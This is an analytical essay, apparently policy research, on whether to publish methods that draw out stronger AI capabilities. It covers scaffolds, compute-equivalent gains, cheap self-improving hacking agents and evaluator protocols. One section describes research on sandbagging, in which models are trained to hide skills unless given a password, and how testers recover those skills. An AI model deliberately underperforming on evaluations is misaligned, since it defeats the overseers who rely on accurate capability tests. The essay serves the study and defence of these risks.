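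Detection may not solve this, partly because attackers can use a published detector to select the outputs it misses. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" found that text from its generator, Grover, became harder to detect after being filtered this way, unless the detector was retrained on the new examples. Detecting fake voices would also require someone to monitor ordinary calls, which would cause false alarms and reduce privacy.

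Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt that defenders learn much from publication. The defenders are often large technology companies that employ many AI researchers and could have reached the same insight themselves. Some hostile governments could have too, but Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging all potential attackers by the most capable ones, since most could not have.

The contrast between AI and software is smaller than Shevlane and Dafoe suggest. They describe software patches as taking weeks to write and spreading easily, but Cyentia found that organisations often take months to install them. Their argument is also about social vulnerabilities, so it applies less to AI methods that find flaws in software. Vendors can patch those flaws even if nobody can patch the method. And a developer that hosts its own model can sometimes change it for all users at once, which is easier than changing a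 million locks.

Shevlane and Dafoe sensibly recommend assessing a whole line of research, including the methods likely to follow, and not only the limitations of one model. Some critics thought GPT-2 was harmless because its text was hard to steer, but Grover and another model soon let users specify details such as a headline.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes a tradition of "security by transparency" that goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. He held that a secure system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. The usual version of this principle assumes that the key remains secret. This is a good standard for designers, since a safeguard that works only while nobody understands it may fail at any time. But publishing a weakness in an existing system improves security only if somebody can build a better system and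 get people to use it.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) accepts that openness has mostly helped defenders of ordinary software. It also lists advantages of openness for AI models, such as outside scrutiny, faster progress and less concentration of power in a few companies. But it expects attackers to benefit more as models become more capable. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards or train new abilities into it. Repairs are slow and difficult, and developers can't make anyone install them. People who want to misuse a model have good reason to keep the unrepaired version. The paper proposes alternatives that preserve some of the benefits of openness, such as staged release and special access for researchers and auditors.

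A published elicitation method also cannot be recalled. But it does not include a model, so a reader who has access only to hosted models still has to get past the developer's controls.

### If someone else will publish anyway

Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should ignore this argument. If each author discounts her own contribution because others would publish anyway, the whole field may publish something that none of them wanted to be public. They suggest that authors ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. OpenAI, however, listed the likelihood and timing of publication by others among the factors in its decision to release a larger version of GPT-2 in May.

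The events of 2019 partly support both positions. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had released a full-size model, and some had explicitly adopted staged release. An independent programmer who had tried to copy the full model planned to release his version but changed his mind after talking to people, as he explains in *Addendum*. This suggests that one group's restraint can influence others, and that a forecast that others will publish may be wrong because they can be persuaded not to.

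Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues released *OpenGPT-2*, a full-size copy of GPT-2, before OpenAI released the original. They argued that OpenAI's delay could protect people only if the model was hard to replicate, and they set out to show that it wasn't. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication. The prediction that someone else would publish the model came true partly because people who believed it released a copy themselves.

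A norm of restraint also works only if nearly every group able to publish follows it. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of publishing a method, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Asking what the whole field should do is a good way to choose a norm, but not to predict what the field will do. When OpenAI and DeepMind later kept their large language models closed, other organisations, including EleutherAI and Meta, released their own.

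Even so, the likelihood that others will publish does not by itself justify publishing first. In the example where defenders can repair only a tenth of the systems, suppose publication adds 20 units of harm a year and prevents 5. If another group will certainly publish in six months, publishing now adds about 10 units and prevents about 2.5. The net harm is smaller, but publishing still does more harm than good. The other group's plans reverse the decision only if they change something else, for example if that group would not warn defenders and the author could.

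How long withholding a tool would delay attackers also matters. Howard expected at least a couple of months to pass before anyone copied GPT-2, and the full-size copy from Brown appeared after about six. By 2024, according to Willison, training a model of that class from scratch cost around $20, compared with Howard's figure of $100,000. Withholding the model could therefore only have delayed attackers, and the value of the delay depended on what defenders could do in the meantime.

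## How much does an elicitation method add, and who gains?

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles that people can solve, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark. The model scored 62.7% with one harness, or agent scaffold, and 99.9% with another, so the better scaffold seemed to add 37 points.

The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and their score depends on how few actions they need compared with human testers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks, so Astra also kept its private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the history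 when it grew too long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

A tester who had only the Standard harness would have badly underestimated what Astra can do in these games. But the results don't give a single figure for how much OpenAI's context management adds. The two headline scores come from different effort levels, and when the effort level is the same, the difference ranges from 36 to 81 points depending on the level. The adapter's scores are also so close to 100% that a better scaffold could hardly have scored higher.

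The method was not new either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same two features in July. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with a scaffold that discarded its reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew long. With both features on, it scored 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work with these features and already used them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. The Standard harness therefore lacks features that many of OpenAI's customers already have. ARC Prize leaves them out on purpose, because a plain scaffold lets it compare models from different developers on equal terms.

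A benchmark gain compares a method with the tester's baseline, but uplift, meaning how much the method helps a reader, depends on what that reader would otherwise have used. The July article gave nothing to someone who runs GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, but a reader whose own scaffold was discarding the model's reasoning could have used it to fix the problem the same day. Neither article tested tasks a criminal would want done, so we don't know how much the same features would help with an intrusion.

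People can also easily credit the model with a gain that came from the scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the improvement is about 55 points. The other 37 of the apparent 92 points came from changing the scaffold and the effort level.

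### What is a method worth in training compute?

Points on one benchmark are hard to compare with points on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of compute *C*, and an elicitation method then raises its score. If reaching the same score through training alone would have taken *C′*, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*.

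One of their examples concerns a model that writes many solutions to a maths problem while a second model, the verifier, picks the best. Teaching the verifier to check every step of the reasoning, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by about 8 points from 52%. A larger model with about 200 times as much training compute scored 72% with the older kind of verifier, so 200 times the compute was worth 20 points. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, the 8 points are worth

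$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

times as much training compute.

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning, where a method needed it, usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, although some methods made each answer about a hundred times as expensive. The computing to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million. Many more people could therefore afford to improve a leading model than to train one.

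These estimates are rough, partly because Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers, which may have used benchmarks that favoured their own methods. The unit also becomes meaningless where extra training barely helps, because even a small improvement then seems equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. For one combination of methods on a maths benchmark, the formula gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues called some of their results implausibly high. They also suspected that gains shrink when methods are combined, so two methods with a gain of 5 each probably give less than 25 together. For many agent scaffolds the gain can't be calculated, because a model that can't run code or open a web page won't learn to do so from more training.

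METR (2024) tested how much outsiders can add once a developer has done its own work. It used 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, writing a small program or finding an answer on the web. GPT-4 solved 5% of them after its initial training. The version that OpenAI trained further and released in June 2023 solved 30% with nearly the same simple scaffold. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the score to 38%, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

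OpenAI's further training thus added about three times as much as METR's work did. Davidson and colleagues counted that kind of training among their enhancements, and it produced some of their largest gains. An outsider who starts from a finished product has fewer easy improvements left to find.

METR considered its results inconclusive. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained version, which probably exaggerates OpenAI's share of the gain. It also lacked full access to the model's parameters, so someone with an open-weight model might achieve more than METR did. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one, so people who copy a published scaffold sometimes get a weaker agent than they could have written themselves.

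### Hacking agents on a small budget

Outsiders seem able to add more when the task is breaking into computers. Two studies from 2025 tested this with capture-the-flag challenges, in which players find hidden text by exploiting a deliberately flawed system.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker with a small budget could improve an agent without expert advice or a stronger model. They used an open-weight model from the Qwen family and an existing scaffold. The agent initially solved 58% of 36 test challenges from a competition for high-school students. The researchers then tried five kinds of improvement, including more attempts and further training on the agent's own successes. Letting the model revise its instructions after a failure worked best. With eight hours on one high-end chip, for less than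 $36, performance rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to at least 81%, which is about eight more challenges solved.

Part of this gain comes from comparing one attempt with several. Wei and colleagues think this is fair because a hacker usually knows when an attack has worked, so he doesn't need another way to pick out the correct answer. But the comparison is fair only when failed attempts have no consequences. An attacker can try a thousand times to get into a copy of Larder on his own computer, whereas an office's live server may lock the account after five failures. Methods that improve a single attempt in advance, such as further training, were more expensive, so $36 buys much less against a live target.

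The study supports secrecy less than its headline suggests. If a model can find much of the improvement by itself for $36, an attacker doesn't need anyone to publish the improved agent. He does need to know that such a cheap search works, but the study made that public.

Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, offered prizes to outsiders instead. They work at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, and suspected that individual testing teams were missing a lot. Earlier researchers had reported success rates of up to 40% on one benchmark of hacking skill. A team that included Petrov and Volkov reached 92% after five weeks of elicitation.

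In March 2025 Palisade and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, held a 48-hour contest between AI agents and human teams, with $7,500 in prizes. Outside teams entered five of the seven agents, and Palisade entered two. Four of the agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the best of them, CAI, finished in the top 5% of about 400 registered teams. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold. Another of the four took its developer 17 hours, and a third was an off-the-shelf programming agent that Palisade had given a suitable prompt.

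The extra 480 hours of work therefore made the finish slightly faster at most. But the leading agents all solved 19 of 20 challenges, which makes it hard to tell how much they differ in ability. In a harder contest later that month, CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and the off-the-shelf agent solved 5. About two-thirds of those challenges required an agent to interact with other machines, which Palisade's scaffold wasn't built to do. CAI might also have done better with more time, since *CAI* (2025) says that it stopped competing actively after the first three hours. A careful scaffold seems to matter more as tasks become harder and more varied, though two contests are weak evidence for that.

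### How long do the gains last?

Exploit code stops being useful wherever somebody installs a patch, whereas an elicitation method often stops being useful because a developer has trained the same behaviour into its models. Davidson and colleagues estimated that asking a model to think step by step gave a compute-equivalent gain above 9 on many benchmarks. OpenAI now trains its models to reason before they answer, so the instruction adds much less. People who would never have thought to ask for step-by-step reasoning now benefit from it too.

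Some results from 2026 suggest that scaffolds matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent scaffolds, compares scores on programming tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold. The later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one. A higher starting score leaves less room for improvement, but this doesn't fully explain the smaller gain, because the gain also shrank as a share of failures. The older model failed about 30% fewer tasks with its best scaffold than with its worst, while the newer model failed only about 3% fewer with the elaborate scaffold than with the simple one. However, people may not have tested the weakest old scaffolds on the newer model, which would make its range look narrower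 than it is.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found no such decline on GAIA, a benchmark of more general tasks for AI assistants. The results contradicted its initial prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among Anthropic's models, the elicitation gap grew with capability on the harder questions. *Mingbird* (2026), which reviews this and similar work, says that changing the scaffold altered a single model's score by up to 28 points. It also cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models changed with the scaffold.

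Developers train their models heavily for programming, which may explain why the gap has closed there first. METR suggested in 2024 that more dangerous abilities might be further from what developers had optimised for and so leave outsiders more to find. If so, elicitation methods could keep their value longest where people worry most about misuse. Hacking may be an exception because it draws on ordinary programming skill. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites the AI Security Institute's suggestion that hacking ability may be a by-product of general progress in reasoning, coding and working independently.

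A method can also help models that its authors never tested it on. *MemoHarness* (2026) tuned a scaffold on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and then applied it unchanged to six others. All six improved on a benchmark of command-line work, by an average of 9.8 points, compared with 8.4 for the original model. GLM-5, an open-weight model, gained 23.3 points. An author who tests a method only on a closely monitored commercial model could therefore underestimate how much it helps a model that nobody monitors.

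### Novices, skilled attackers and states

Novices are unlikely to discover a new elicitation method themselves, so publication could matter most for them. Copying a prompt takes no skill, but running an agent that needs its own server and an open-weight model takes some, though an AI assistant can help with the installation. Wei and colleagues warn that cheap self-improvement could help less sophisticated attackers because it doesn't require expert knowledge. Somebody still has to set up the process, however, and few novices could do that from a written description, so releasing working code would probably help them much more than releasing the idea alone.

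Novices may also be able to get a decent scaffold by asking an AI model, in which case a published one would help them less. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, AI models wrote scaffolds for a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, and raised its average score from 48.8% to 76.3%. All 57 runs beat the baseline. This is weaker evidence about open-ended attacks, because the AI models had example questions to practise on and some of their scaffolds answered questions using fixed rules.

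**Skilled attackers** can use almost any published method and could work out many of them on their own, so publication mostly saves them time and money. If a criminal group would need five weeks to develop a method that remains useful for a year, publication gives the group about a tenth more time to use it. If a programmer's time costs $100 an hour, downloading an agent that took 500 hours to build also saves $50,000. Public attack tools similarly saved intruders the cost of writing their own.

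Some elicitation methods would take even skilled people a long time to develop. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* reports that a model found all nine target bugs with help from a specialised scaffold, and that no amount of tuning let the same model recover them by itself. Building the scaffold took months of work and a good knowledge of software flaws. The paper answers the objection that few attackers could build one by arguing that scaffolds become a commodity once published. If so, publishing such a scaffold gives months of specialist work to anyone skilled enough to run it. The scaffold could then help ordinary criminals a lot, though it might add little for an expert team.

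**Well-funded states** can hire people to build scaffolds and have had reason to do so for years. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* asserts that neither state-aligned groups nor organised crime is short of scaffolds. This is plausible for the richest intelligence agencies. It is harder to judge for the rest because, as Bejtlich noted about attack tools, a group that uses a public tool may or may not have its own. A smaller state with competent hackers and few AI engineers may be closer to the skilled criminals than to the richest agencies.

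All these attackers also need a model that will carry out their requests. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) says that open-weight models still trail the best closed ones at hacking but that the gap is narrowing. It reports that in a joint British and American assessment in July 2026, an open-weight model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. As such models improve, an elicitation method becomes more useful to people whom no developer can block. The paper also cites a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A method that raises a benchmark score without making attacks harder to detect may help intruders less than the score implies.

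### AI developers

The dispute over attack tools was mostly about whether they helped attackers or defenders more. Metasploit doesn't help anyone build a more powerful operating system, but an elicitation method can help its readers build more powerful AI, even if nobody misuses it.

Developers often know an elicitation method before it is published. They employ many of the people best able to find one, and they have reason to look because better performance brings in customers. OpenAI was using retained reasoning and condensed histories in its own products before it published how they affected its ARC-AGI-3 scores. But a method that is routine at one company may be new to a smaller competitor, and an outsider occasionally finds one that every developer has missed. Successful entries in the prize contest came from individuals and small teams as well as from an AI company.

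Once developers know about a method, they can do more with it than anyone else, because they can use a better scaffold to produce training data, while a criminal can only run it. The developer has the model attempt many tasks with the scaffold, keeps the successful attempts, and trains the model on them so that it learns to do some of the same tasks unaided. Davidson and colleagues describe a version for programming, in which a model wrote puzzles and solutions, a computer checked them, and the model trained on the correct ones. This gave a compute-equivalent gain above 22 and used about 0.04% of the original training compute.

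Wei and colleagues did something similar on a tiny scale when they trained their hacking agent on 33 of its own successful attempts. The agent improved on challenges it hadn't seen. Doubling the number of passes over the same 33 attempts made the agent's answers less varied, so it gained less from repeated tries. A large developer can avoid this problem more easily because it can collect far more examples.

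Developers that have fallen behind can also train their models on a stronger model's answers. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 10 in one such case, and note that this can't improve the most advanced models because there is no stronger model to learn from. A published method that improves a leading model's answers can therefore help competing developers twice, by letting them use the method and by giving them better answers to train on.

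A large gain needn't mean a large change in the pace of development. Suppose a developer quadruples its training compute every year. A method with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 is then worth

$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln 4} \approx 1.2 \text{ years}$$

of that growth, on the tasks it helps with. If the developer would have found the method three months later anyway, publication gives it the benefit for only those three months. Its models are temporarily more than a year ahead of where they would have been, and after that they are roughly back on the old path. The effect lasts longer if the developer uses the three months to attract investment or to speed up its own research.

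A method may also reach people who never read about it, through developers. If the maker of an open-weight model trains in the behaviour that the method elicits, a novice who downloads the next version gets the gain without installing a scaffold. An author who asks only whether novices could follow her paper will miss this. But the developer might have trained in the same behaviour without her paper, so her contribution is again how much sooner it happened.

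### Is faster development a reason to keep quiet?

People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe generally want more time to learn how to control it and pass laws about it. For them, a publication that speeds up development does harm even if no reader intends to misuse it. Yet some researchers who share this fear favour publishing their findings on language model agents, including small improvements in how to build them.

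The most widely accepted reason for sharing elicitation methods is that underestimating AI is dangerous. A developer that doesn't know what its model can do will spend too little on security, and governments tend to act when they see evidence of a dangerous ability. Supporters also expect outsiders to learn the most from such evidence. Developers work with the models every day and are already moving about as fast as they can, so the evidence should change their behaviour less.

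Another reason concerns gains that nobody has collected yet. If better scaffolds could greatly improve existing models and few people are working on them, the improvement may come suddenly once investors notice. Publishing early spreads it out. Suppose that publication brings progress forward by one day now and slows it by *r* days later, because developers have used up an easy improvement. Suppose also that a day of preparation later on, when the risks are clearer, is worth *w* times as much as a day now. Publication then does more good than harm if

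$$r \times w > 1$$

If developers lose half a day later and later days are worth twice as much, the two effects cancel out.

The last reason is that scaffolds may be a relatively safe way to make AI more capable. A scaffold divides a task into steps that people can read, whereas the reasoning inside a larger model is hard to inspect. If AI is going to reach a certain level of ability anyway, supporters would rather it did so through smaller models and better scaffolds.

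Later evidence has weakened this last argument. Critics objected in 2023 that developers would probably train models on whole tasks, and that the readable steps would then matter less. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit their prediction better. With the Standard harness, Astra relied on notes that anyone could read. The Provider Adapter raised its score by preserving reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't see. Some scaffolds make a model's work easier to follow, but authors can't assume that theirs will.

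The argument about uncollected gains depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. Early work on scaffolds also trains engineers, attracts investment and produces software that makes the next improvement easier. These effects reduce *r* and could make it negative, in which case publication speeds up development now and later. The argument was probably strongest when few people were working on agents. Developers now build scaffolds for their own products and train models to use them, so publication probably has fewer easy gains left to use up. For the same reason, a typical publication speeds developers up less than it would have in 2023.

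The argument for informing the public is stronger, but it supports publishing results more than methods. A government can learn that a model is good at hacking without receiving the agent used to show it. It is easy to publish results without the method when the method is 500 hours of code, but harder when it is something like OpenAI's two settings. Readers had to know about the settings to understand why Astra had two scores, and the explanation, "retain the reasoning and condense the history", also gives them most of the method.

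Supporters of sharing had small improvements in mind, and publishing those probably has little effect on developers. Critics worried that an evaluator might someday find a large improvement by chance. An evaluator who routinely publishes her scaffolds would need to recognize such an improvement before releasing it, so she would have to measure the gain against the best methods already in use as well as against a bare model.

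## What can defenders do with a published elicitation method?

Defenders can use an elicitation method to find out how dangerous a model could become when others use it. A developer can rerun its safety tests with the method and strengthen its safeguards if the model does better than expected. Outside evaluators can check the developer's results, and governments can find out whether the tests their rules rely on miss something. The owner of an exposed system can run an agent improved by the method against their own servers before a criminal does. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute described a similar exercise, in which its engineers used leading models to look for misconfigurations in their own research platform.

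Weak elicitation can make a test underestimate a model's abilities by a wide margin. Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking skill, reported success rates of 5% on one class of memory flaw and 24% on a harder class. According to Petrov and Volkov, Google's Project Zero then reached 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent.

### When has a tester done enough?

An evaluator can always try one more prompt, so she needs a rule for when to stop. METR's guidelines from 2024 start with basic fine-tuning, good tools and a decent scaffold. The evaluator then practises on one set of tasks, keeps another set for the final test, and sorts the model's failures by how easily more elicitation would fix them:

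- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that works on nearly every task. For example, a bug in the scaffold may cut off the instructions. The evaluator corrects these even during the final test, or simply counts the attempt as a success.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. She tries to reduce them on the practice tasks, but those that remain in the final test count against the model.
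- **Tradeoffs** have a fix that helps on one task and may hurt on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of its computing budget, but one that checks less will make more mistakes elsewhere. She can treat these as spurious, or fix what she can in practice and count the rest as failures.

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 final tasks, and the other 60 consist of 25 spurious failures, 10 tradeoffs and 25 real failures. A plain test would report 40%. METR's procedure gives 65% if the evaluator counts every spurious failure as a success, or 75% if she also counts the tradeoffs. These scores may be too high, because a model that gets past a formatting error can still fail at the next step. But spurious failures do occur in professional tests. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts of test runs and found refusals and faulty use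 of tools.

A published method can turn a real failure into a spurious one. One of METR's examples of a real failure is a model that can't fit everything it has learned during a long task into its context. OpenAI's article on retaining reasoning and condensing the history described a fix for much the same problem, so an evaluator who has read it should no longer count such failures against the model.

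At the end, METR asks the evaluator to declare that she knows of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. She has to vouch only that no known approach would predictably do so, even if another team might find one that works by trying a hundred strategies. If the inventor of a powerful method keeps it private, other evaluators can honestly sign a declaration that is wrong. METR suggests checking declarations later by asking another team to beat the score. It has not tested whether failures fall into these three types.

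### How AISI runs its experiments

AISI's protocol is a checklist for experiments on elicitation. Researchers following it choose a suitable baseline, run a small pilot study, look for egregious failures and try all the prompting techniques that might help. They also report methods that didn't work, so that colleagues don't waste time on them. AISI says such experiments can also represent different attackers. A tester can then estimate what each type of attacker would get from the same model. A lone criminal, for example, may be able to write a good prompt but unable to pay for a group of agents that check each other's work.

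Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and each prompt really has a 50% success rate. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 63% by luck, but only about 50% on new questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of nine countries and the European Union, therefore advises testers to divide their questions into three groups: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% of the total for tuning prompts, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The guidance refers readers to AISI's protocol for details, so a method that AISI developed for its own staff now reaches evaluators around the world. Publishing it carried little risk, because knowing how to divide up test questions is of almost no use to a criminal.

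Testers also have to decide how much computing power an agent may use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that testers need to set high limits to see what recent models can do in hacking tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, higher limits change both a model's measured ability and how fast the best models appear to improve. METR (2026) concludes that if a score keeps rising with spending, the measure has to take the spending into account.

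### Models that hide a skill

A model might deliberately perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can't easily tell whether they have overcome it, because they don't know how well the model could do. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to reveal a skill only when the prompt contained a password. They could measure the true skill with the password, then try to recover it without the password.

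The researchers tested three ways to recover a skill that models had been trained to hide unless given a password. These were prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes some of the numbers a model computes internally. They also made a tougher set of models with circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing unless the password is present. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the skill from both kinds of model, but steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the tougher models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever testers have the access it requires.

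Later work suggests why fine-tuning did best. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) found that circuit-breaking diverts the model's internal activity again at every step, so the model undoes any fixed correction. Fine-tuning can change the parameters that do the diverting. Its advantage is probably larger in programming, because a program may need 200 correct steps in a row, while a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter. A method that restores each step 99% of the time would produce a correct program only about 13% of the time.

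Le and colleagues also partly overturned the verdict on steering. In a small Qwen model, they found an internal quantity that was about −28 when the skill was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. The model kept answering badly until the quantity rose to roughly 31, then recovered abruptly, so steering that raised it too little had almost no effect. They instead set such quantities directly to their unlocked values at a few points in the model. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered at least 94% of the hidden performance in each of eleven models that they had locked with passwords. It also recovered 99% and 94% in two of the models that Hofstätter's team had released, but only 44% in a third. For these password-locked models, they got the unlocked values by running the model with the password, which a tester facing real sandbagging wouldn't have.

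*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the testers' task more realistic by not telling them which models were hiding something. A team received five models, two of which did worse on purpose. Without training the models, the team judged only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbagging. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team still judged only two of the five correctly. These errors matter less to a tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, since she can report the higher score whatever caused it.

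These results come from models that people trained to hide a skill, and Taylor and colleagues warn that other forms of sandbagging may be harder to remove. Fine-tuning on human examples can also miss ways of working that suit a model better than human methods do. In an example from Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did on the same research tasks.

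### When a developer withholds its method

A reader who sees only a low score can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the tester used a poor method. She also can't check whether the tester matched a real attacker's resources or tuned the prompts on the final test questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, gave one policy 75% for justifying its elicitation. The policy named fine-tuning, groups of agents and useful tools, but the reviewers wanted to know what resources it assumed attackers would have and how much computing power the developer used for fine-tuning.

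*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that even a full description of an elicitation method wouldn't prove that a model is safe, because someone may later find a better method. The description does let other people look for a better method and rerun the old test when they find one.

### Why there is usually no patch

If a scaffold helps a model find flaws like Larder's, training the model to lose that skill would protect offices from one attack tool, but the engineers who fix such flaws would no longer have its help. Developers therefore try to control how people use the skill. They can train the model to refuse requests for attacks, though a penetration tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing in the same words. They can monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour over many requests. They can also limit access, which works well against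 methods that need more than a prompt, because a published fine-tuning method doesn't help someone who can't fine-tune the model. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an arrangement in which evaluators may fine-tune a model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored service. Vendors and offices can also fix the flaws that the improved agent finds, which protects them whatever model the attacker uses.

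A developer can sometimes keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help with biological weapons. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls this filtering the biggest advance so far, but still describes the barriers as frighteningly low. Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer can't use it to protect an existing model when somebody publishes a new method. It also suits knowledge that few people need, and removing everything that could help a hacker would remove much of the material on programming.

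### Hosted models and downloaded copies

The provider of a hosted model can rerun its tests whenever someone publishes a better method, as Redwood Research recommends, and change the safeguards for every user if the results are worrying. In October 2024, AISI also suggested testing again after release if users gain new ways to elicit a model's abilities, such as access to fine-tuning.

Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous to offer without extra safeguards once it solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 30% at release, and new elicitation methods add 8 percentage points a year, so it reaches the limit after two and a half years. If the developer hosts the model and tests it every three months with the latest methods, it will notice within three months and can respond. The developer of an open-weight model may notice just as quickly, but it can't change the copies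 people already have. To keep those copies below the limit for five years, it would have had to release a model that solved less than 10% of the tasks at release.

In practice, nobody can calculate the necessary margin so neatly. Redwood Research argues that a developer probably can't build a test team to match the entire machine-learning research community, which will keep finding better methods after the model is released. It also points out that testers, like attackers, can read whatever the community has published. A team of 100 full-time testers could therefore stay ahead of terrorists acting alone. Publication helps such a team keep up with attackers who depend on published work, but the team can't test a model this year with a method that appears next year.

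An old open-weight model also adds less danger when people can download better ones. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss-120b on most of its biology tests. If stronger models keep appearing, attackers will probably use a new elicitation method on those instead.

### Published methods in later decisions

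The clearest example from 2025 and 2026 of published elicitation work affecting views of a safeguard is data filtering in biology models. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a post from a Princeton technology policy centre, describes experiments in which researchers used common techniques to recover harmful knowledge from models filtered this way. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites published experiments of this kind and concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not stop them. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering worked well in open-weight protein models but might not survive fine-tuning.

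OpenAI used elicitation to help decide whether to release gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both areas, and it was not much more capable than other open-weight models. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The case shows that elicitation can affect a decision, but OpenAI developed the method itself and didn't need a published one.

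Neither case shows a developer raising its risk rating for a model because an outsider published a method. The biology experiments come closest. They gave people a reason to rely less on filtering, but they changed opinions about a type of safeguard, not the rating of a particular model.

### Could defenders learn of it privately?

Someone who invents an elicitation method and wants better safeguards on a hosted model needs to tell only the model's provider, since nobody else can change the model. Private notice also gives the provider time to add monitoring before criminals hear about the method. Developers and evaluators already have some of the contacts needed for private notice. In September 2025, for example, AISI described its continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models.

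Trusted reviewers can also check a test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers document their elicitation and submit the report and transcripts to independent review. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests where that is safe, and outside experts to assess those assumptions. Other readers would have to trust the reviewers, but that is better than having no check.

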